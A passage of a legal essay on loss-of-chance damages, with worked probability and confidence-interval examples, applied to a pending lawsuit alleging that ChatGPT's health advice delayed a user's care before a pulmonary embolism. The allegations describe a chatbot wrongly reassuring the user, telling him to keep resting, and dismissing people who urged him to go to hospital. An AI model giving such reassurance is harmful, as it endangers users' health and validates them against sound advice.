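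Simons sees the case for symmetry but doubts that courts would accept so large a departure from the ordinary standard of proof. Symmetry would also conflict with the current practice of letting plaintiffs choose between proving causation in the usual way and claiming for a lost chance. He knows of no court that has officially adopted the idea, though a Missouri trial judge seems to have done something similar. The patient's chance of survival had dropped from 60% to 3%, enough for full damages, but the judge apparently cut the award to 57% of that amount.

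Outside medicine, where reliable statistics are rarer, Pressman would have courts decide case by case whether the probabilities are too speculative to use. He would also keep rebuttable legal presumptions that treat a probability as zero or one, so many ordinary claims would end as they do now.

### What a study has to supply

An expert can compute either formula from the risk of death with the delay and the risk without it, over the same period and for patients like this one. The ratio formula requires only the ratio of these two risks, so a study that reports a risk ratio of 1.5 and nothing else is enough to set the award at a third of F. The subtraction award could still be anything from almost nothing to a third of F, depending on how common death is.

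Simons imagines the reverse case, in which an expert is confident that an error reduced the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but is unsure whether it fell from 45% to 25% or from 35% to 15%. Subtraction gives 20% of F in both cases. The ratio gives 20 ÷ 75 = 27% in the first and 20 ÷ 85 = 24% in the second. He thinks the problem will be rare, because studies that report the difference usually report both levels.

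Experts often take the two risks from survival rates by cancer stage, as the widow's expert did in *Herskovits*. Because of lead time and differences in how fast tumours grow, the loss calculated from those rates can be too high. Simons cites other mistakes by courts, such as treating a five-year survival rate as if five years were the longest the patient could have lived, or overlooking that some patients would have died of other causes.

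The average rate may also be wrong for a particular patient. Oklahoma's supreme court treats survival statistics as a base estimate, which the jury should adjust for facts about the patient. For example, suppose the average risk of death is 30% without the delay and 45% with it, but patients of this age and tumour type have risks of 20% and 45%. Using the second pair of figures raises the probability of causation from 33% to 56%, which entitles the family to full damages. However, estimates for narrower groups are less precise.

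### From a confidence interval to an award

Suppose a study follows 200 patients diagnosed promptly, of whom 60 die, and 200 diagnosed late, of whom 90 die. The risks of death are 30% and 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.6 to 24.4 percentage points. Multiplying both ends by F gives the range for the subtraction award.

The interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.16 to 1.95. Putting each end into the formula for the excess fraction, 1 − 1 ÷ (risk ratio), gives a ratio award of 13% to 49% of F. The table shows the results for full damages of $1 million, with the same two risks and studies of different sizes.

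| Patients in each group | Subtraction: $150,000 | Ratio: $333,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $17,000 to $283,000 | $35,000 to $539,000 |
| 200 | $56,000 to $244,000 | $134,000 to $487,000 |
| 800 | $103,000 to $197,000 | $240,000 to $415,000 |

Even with 800 patients in each group, the top of each range is nearly twice the bottom. With 100 patients per group, the upper end of the ratio passes 50%, so the award under the ordinary rule would be the full $1 million instead of $539,000. Those data are compatible with both an award of almost nothing and full compensation. A jury has to name one figure, and the central estimate is the obvious choice, but an expert who gives only that figure hides how easily another study of the same size could have produced a different one.

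These ranges allow only for chance, not for confounding. If 36% of the patients diagnosed late would have died even with a prompt diagnosis, the correct awards are $90,000 by subtraction and $200,000 by ratio.

Sometimes the greatest uncertainty is about which survival statistics apply to the patient. In *Matsuyama*, which reached the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the experts put five-year survival at stage 2 between 25% and 50%. Subtracting the 0% to 5% chance that remained after the negligence gives an award between $175,000 and $437,500. But one set of figures before the jury showed survival of between 60% and 90% at stage 1. If the jurors had decided that the cancer was still at stage 1 when Birnbaum was first negligent, those figures would have satisfied the ordinary test, and the family could have recovered the whole $875,000.

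## Applying loss of chance to a claim about AI advice

Courts developed loss of chance for patients who had already gone to a doctor. Someone who relied on a chatbot may never have gone, so a claim about AI advice must first establish that the user would have sought care without that advice. Scott Winters, who lives in Florida, is suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over advice he received before a pulmonary embolism. According to Quartz, the New York Times reported that his appears to be the first case to allege that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who had asked it medical questions.

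### What Winters alleges

The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, is dated 21 July 2026. Everything in this table is an allegation that no court has tested.

| Date | Allegation |
|---|---|
| From 2022 | Winters develops health problems and sees several doctors, who largely dismiss his symptoms |
| June 2024 | He starts using ChatGPT |
| 16 October 2024 | He asks about a numb thigh, and the reply explains when to seek care and recommends consulting a healthcare provider |
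| Early 2025 | Replies offer him treatment plans and mention seeing a professional less often |
| 4 June 2025 | He has a sudden dizzy spell at home, and a reply interprets his vital signs as normal |
| 8 June | A worse spell forces him to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew finds him stable, and ChatGPT later advises him to take it easy |
| 10 June | Too dizzy to stand, he crawls to the bathroom, and a reply explains how to get back to his recliner |
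| About two weeks before 13 July | A reply advises him to keep resting until he has had at least 8 to 10 more episodes |
| 13 July, hours before the emergency | He mentions tenderness in his groin, and the reply describes it as very likely minor and not dangerous |
| 13 July, morning | He calls 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and hospital staff find massive clots in both lungs |

The advice to wait for more episodes is the lawyers' paraphrase. The sentence they quote is a narrower assurance that Winters was nowhere near the number of episodes that leaves people permanently bedbound. A court would need the whole exchange to judge whether a reasonable reader would have taken that sentence as advice not to see a doctor. Because chat logs preserve wording and dates, the two sides will probably argue more about what the replies caused than about what they contained.

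OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Pusateri added that this is in the terms of service, and that newer versions are better at recognising when someone should see a professional.

Winters's case is still at an early stage. Since February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court has been handling a group of lawsuits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The suits raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the court has added Winters's case to the group. The case is unusual there because the litigation mostly concerns suicide and self-harm. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge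 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the group. As of October, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT's advice caused Winters's injury.

### Delay and immobility

Winters blames the advice both for keeping him away from doctors and for keeping him in a recliner. These are different causes, and each needs its own counterfactual.

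Delay could have caused the injury only if clots were already forming in June and a doctor could have treated them before the massive embolism. Some of the medical evidence supports this. The hospital's doctors thought a series of smaller embolisms might have caused his symptoms at home. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters puts the period of serious symptoms at six weeks. The first dizzy spell described in the complaint came 39 days before the embolism.

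The same doctors concluded that the embolism developed because of a lack of mobility. If they are right, weeks of sitting still slowed the blood in his legs until clots formed, and the relevant counterfactual is a June in which he moved around more, whether or not he saw a doctor. But the complaint also says he felt faint whenever he moved around his home, so he would probably have spent much of that month in the recliner even without any advice.

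The two explanations partly conflict. If small clots caused the dizziness on 4 June, they formed before ChatGPT recommended the recliner, so the advice to rest could have made them worse but could not have caused them. If clots formed only after weeks of rest, a scan in early June would have found none. A visit would then have helped only if the doctor had got him moving, prescribed something to prevent clots or arranged to see him again.

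Loss of chance suits the delay claim, in which a patient who is already ill loses some chance of recovery. The immobility claim is closer to an ordinary injury claim, because the advice would have helped cause the illness. OpenAI would be the defendant for both, so a jury that accepted both would not have to divide the harm between the two claims.

### Multiplying the steps

Nobody has published estimates for Winters's own case, so consider an invented user. A chatbot wrongly reassures him about a symptom, he waits two months, and the illness leaves him disabled. To show that the delay caused his disability, he has to establish three things, each with an invented probability:

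1. Without the advice, he would have sought care in time: 0.7
2. A clinician would then have found the illness: 0.8
3. Treatment at that point would have prevented the disability: 0.25

The probability that the advice caused the disability is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.14.

Out of 1,000 such users, 700 would have sought care, clinicians would have found the illness in 560 of them, and treatment would have spared 140. Under the ordinary rule, none of the 1,000 would receive anything. Under a rule of partial damages, each would receive 14% of his full loss. (The 0.25 is the figure for the ratio method, and the subtraction method would start from a smaller number.)

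Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose clinicians now detect this illness in 80% of the patients who have it and see them, but most of those patients come late, with obvious symptoms. Our user would have gone two months earlier, when the signs were fainter. If clinicians detect only half of these early cases, the result falls from 0.14 to about 0.09.

Uncertainty about each step also compounds. If the plausible ranges for the three steps are 0.5 to 0.9, 0.6 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 0.4, the product could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34.

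A court that considers the steps one at a time can reach a very different answer from one that multiplies their probabilities. If the third probability were 0.6, every step would be more likely than not, and a jury could award full damages. But the product would be 0.34, so in about two out of three such cases the advice would have made no difference.

### The evidence for each step in Winters's case

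Several allegations suggest that Winters would have sought care. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need a doctor. Members of his church thought he should go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. He had also attended many medical appointments since 2022. But those appointments had frustrated him, and he had spent many hours researching his symptoms online before he ever used ChatGPT. Without it, he might have gone back to web searches. Some of ChatGPT's replies advised him when to take hydroxyzine, which requires a prescription in the United States, so he may have been in touch with a doctor that June. If he was, it matters whether he would have mentioned the dizziness.

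The defence can argue that a clinician might have missed the problem, since the emergency crew who examined him on 8 June thought his condition stable. Winters can reply that a hospital could have scanned him, which the crew could not do at the church.

The value of treatment depends on when he would have gone to a doctor. A visit on 10 June would have left 33 days to treat him, while a visit on 13 July, prompted by the groin pain, would have left only hours. But a doctor would have been more likely to find the problem on 13 July, because groin pain is a more specific sign of a clot in a leg vein than dizziness is. As the imagined visit moves later, the second probability rises and the third falls. Another reply may therefore have mattered more than the one about his groin, even though that one is the most striking allegation.

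Trials of AI advice could help a little with the first step. Suppose 50 of every 100 people with a symptom see a clinician within two weeks without AI advice, and 46 do with it. Of the 54 who get the advice and don't go, at least 4 (7%) would have gone without it. The true share could be higher if the advice also prompted other people to go. Still, a claimant with only this trial as evidence would be far from 0.7, and would need testimony and a chat log to reach it. A trial limited to wrongly reassuring replies would probably give a higher figure, but it would be unethical to run.

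### Allied Maples and the claimant's own decision

English law has a rule for claims that depend on what both the claimant and others would have done. It comes from *Allied Maples Group v Simmons & Simmons*, a 1995 Court of Appeal decision. Allied Maples had bought a group of shops, and its solicitors had failed to warn it that the contract exposed it to liabilities under old leases. It argued that, with proper advice, it would have negotiated better protection from the seller.

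The court applied a different standard of proof to each half of that argument. Allied Maples had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have tried to renegotiate. It then had to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and the size of that chance would determine the damages. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in 2019 in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors*.

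For the invented user, going to a doctor is the claimant's own act. Since 0.7 is more likely than not, a court following *Allied Maples* would treat it as certain and multiply only the other two figures:

0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

If the first probability were 0.4, he would receive nothing, although the full product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08.

| Probability he would have sought care | Multiplying every step | Settling the first step as yes or no |
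|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% of full damages | 20% |
| 0.51 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.49 | 10% | Nothing |
| 0.4 | 8% | Nothing |

The errors can roughly cancel out in total, but not for each group. With 1,000 users at 0.7 and another 1,000 at 0.4, the advice causes 140 + 80 = 220 disabilities, and the company pays for the equivalent of 200, with all the money going to the first group.

The usual justification is that claimants can testify about their own intentions, and a court can decide whether to believe them, whereas a seller's reaction is harder to reconstruct. This justification is less convincing for medical care, because the ESSENCE study found that people often seek different care from what they had planned. A claimant who knows how the illness ended may also sincerely believe he was about to call a doctor.

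An English court would probably not award the 20% either. *Allied Maples* concerned financial loss, while *Hotson* and *Gregg* require patients to prove on the balance of probabilities that treatment would have worked. The claim would fail on the third step, where the probability is only 0.25. A court might award the 20% if it accepted loss of chance in medicine but applied the English rule to the patient's own decision. American courts are free to do this, but *Allied Maples* does not bind them.

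### Would the doctrine reach a software maker?

Winters does not ask for damages for a lost chance. He alleges that ChatGPT's design and the lack of warnings were a "substantial factor" in his injury, and in California a factor generally does not count as substantial if the same harm would have happened without it. Neither California nor Florida is among the 24 states that Pressman lists as using the doctrine. Even in the 24 states, courts have mostly confined it to medical malpractice.

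*Marder v. G.D. Searle and Co.*, a 1986 decision by a federal court in Maryland, shows the consequences for people injured by products. The plaintiff developed pelvic inflammatory disease after using the company's intrauterine device. The device had raised the risk from 3% to somewhere between 3.9% and 5.7%. Since the risk had not doubled, she could not show that the device had probably caused her illness, and she received nothing. Pressman compares the case with two others:

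| Case | Type of claim | Rise in risk | Excess fraction | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Renzi v. Paredes* | Medical malpractice | 42% to 70% | 40% | Partial |
| *Marder* | Product | 3% to 3.9–5.7% | 23–47% | None |
| *Manko v. United States* | Vaccine | 3.4 times | 71% | Full |

Only the malpractice claim succeeded, even though, at the top of the range, the device was more likely to have caused Marder's illness than the doctor's negligence was to have caused the harm in *Renzi*. Under Pressman's proposal, each plaintiff would receive the percentage in the fourth column. The choice of formula would matter greatly in *Marder*, where subtraction would give only 0.9% to 2.7% of full damages.

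*Marder* is weaker evidence than it first appears that courts treat medical and product claims differently. Four years later, Maryland's highest court rejected loss of chance even in medical malpractice cases, so a malpractice plaintiff with the same figures would probably also have received nothing in Maryland.

Pressman argues for extending the doctrine to these cases because they have the same three features: a person already faces some risk, the defendant wrongly increases it, and the harm occurs. If fairness to victims and the need to deter carelessness justify partial damages against a doctor, they also justify them against a manufacturer. Pressman also thinks that nobody has found a convincing reason to limit the doctrine to medicine, and that this has led some courts to reject it altogether.

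The point about deterrence is especially clear for AI advice, because one flawed model can give the same bad advice to thousands of people, while a doctor sees a limited number of patients.

The reasons the Massachusetts judges gave for limiting the doctrine to medicine apply unevenly to chatbots. Statistics on how illnesses progress are just as good whoever gave the advice, so the third step is no harder to estimate than in a malpractice case. The first step is much harder with a chatbot, because a doctor's patient has already sought care. The judges also relied on patients' expectation that a doctor will take every reasonable step to help them. OpenAI denies offering such a service, but Winters alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him and designed his treatment.

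His claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence could bring his case closer to malpractice. A court that agreed with it might find it odd to protect the company from a rule that applies to licensed doctors. But the presumption he invokes under California's evidence law concerns only whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so he would still have to prove causation. And one of the two licensing statutes he cites took effect in January 2026, about six months after his embolism.

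There are practical objections to extending the doctrine. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health, and many will fall seriously ill whatever it answers. If any increase in risk supported a claim, a person with a 2% probability of causation and a $1 million loss could sue for $20,000, which might not cover the medical experts' fees. Companies would face many such claims, most of them from people they had not harmed. Pressman's exception for speculative probabilities would probably exclude most claims about AI advice until researchers have better estimates of how the advice changes behaviour.

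A product claim also requires proof of a defect. Developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to particular programming, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. A claimant might respond by testing the product statistically. Suppose experts send the same message 100 times each to the current chatbot and to a feasible safer version, and get 30 wrongly reassuring replies from the first and 10 from the second. If the safer version never reassures anyone whom the current one would have warned, two thirds of the current chatbot's wrongly reassuring replies are due to its design. Multiplying by two thirds lowers the invented user's probability from 0.14 to about 0.09.

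### Warnings and the user's choice

ChatGPT carried a warning that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Winters calls this inadequate. Users weigh a general warning against specific replies, and he alleges that reminders to see a professional became rarer as he relied on ChatGPT more. OpenAI can point to its terms of service and to the October 2024 reply, which gave him the right advice.

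A warning may show that the company behaved reasonably, and it may also change the counterfactual. If the wrong was a failure to warn, the comparison is with a chatbot that gave the same answers plus a prominent warning, and Winters must show that he would have heeded it. People who had already ignored one label might well ignore another. If the wrong was the design, the comparison is with a safer chatbot, which might have urged him to go to hospital or refused to answer, though a refusal might only have sent him back to searching the web.

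OpenAI could also argue that Winters chose to stay at home against the advice of people around him. California courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if a jury found the invented user 30% at fault, his 14% would fall to 9.8%. A user's general reluctance to see doctors already lowers the first probability, so it should not also count as fault. Fault concerns whether he was unreasonable to trust the advice he received.

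The advice may also have influenced Winters's decision. When he mentioned that church members thought he should go to hospital, ChatGPT replied that most people "simply don't understand" his approach to recovery. If that reply led him to disregard them, his decision is part of the harm he alleges and a poor reason to excuse the company, but if he had already made up his mind, his decision supports the defence. The order of the messages in the log would help to show which happened.

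### Benefits to other users

Suppose a chatbot's advice saves 30 lives a year by sending people to hospital sooner and causes 20 deaths by wrongly reassuring others, a net saving of ten lives. A doctor who negligently misses one cancer cannot defend himself by pointing to the patients he has cured. The families of the 20 people who died could likewise argue that the net saving is no defence, because their relatives did not share in the benefit.

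The company could reply that it pays for the deaths but collects nothing for the lives saved. If each death cost it $1 million and the service earned less than $20 million, it might withdraw the chatbot, and ten more people would die each year.

This concern carries some weight in product law when deciding whether a design is defective. According to Winters's complaint, one of California's two tests is whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits. A net benefit should not be enough to pass, because a better design may be available. If a version that asked more questions would save 28 people and cause 5 deaths, it would save a net 13 more lives than the old version, and the company would have little excuse for keeping the old one.

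Once a claimant has proved a defect and shown that it harmed him, benefits to others should not reduce his damages. An expert could still count those benefits indirectly by estimating the average effect of all AI advice, but that average is irrelevant to a person who received a bad reply.

The benefits matter most for the court orders that Winters wants. He wants ChatGPT to refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusals, and he wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. On the invented figures, refusing every such request would prevent the 20 deaths, but the 30 people whom the advice saves would die. Before making such an order, a court would need to know how many people AI advice brings to care sooner as well as how many it delays.
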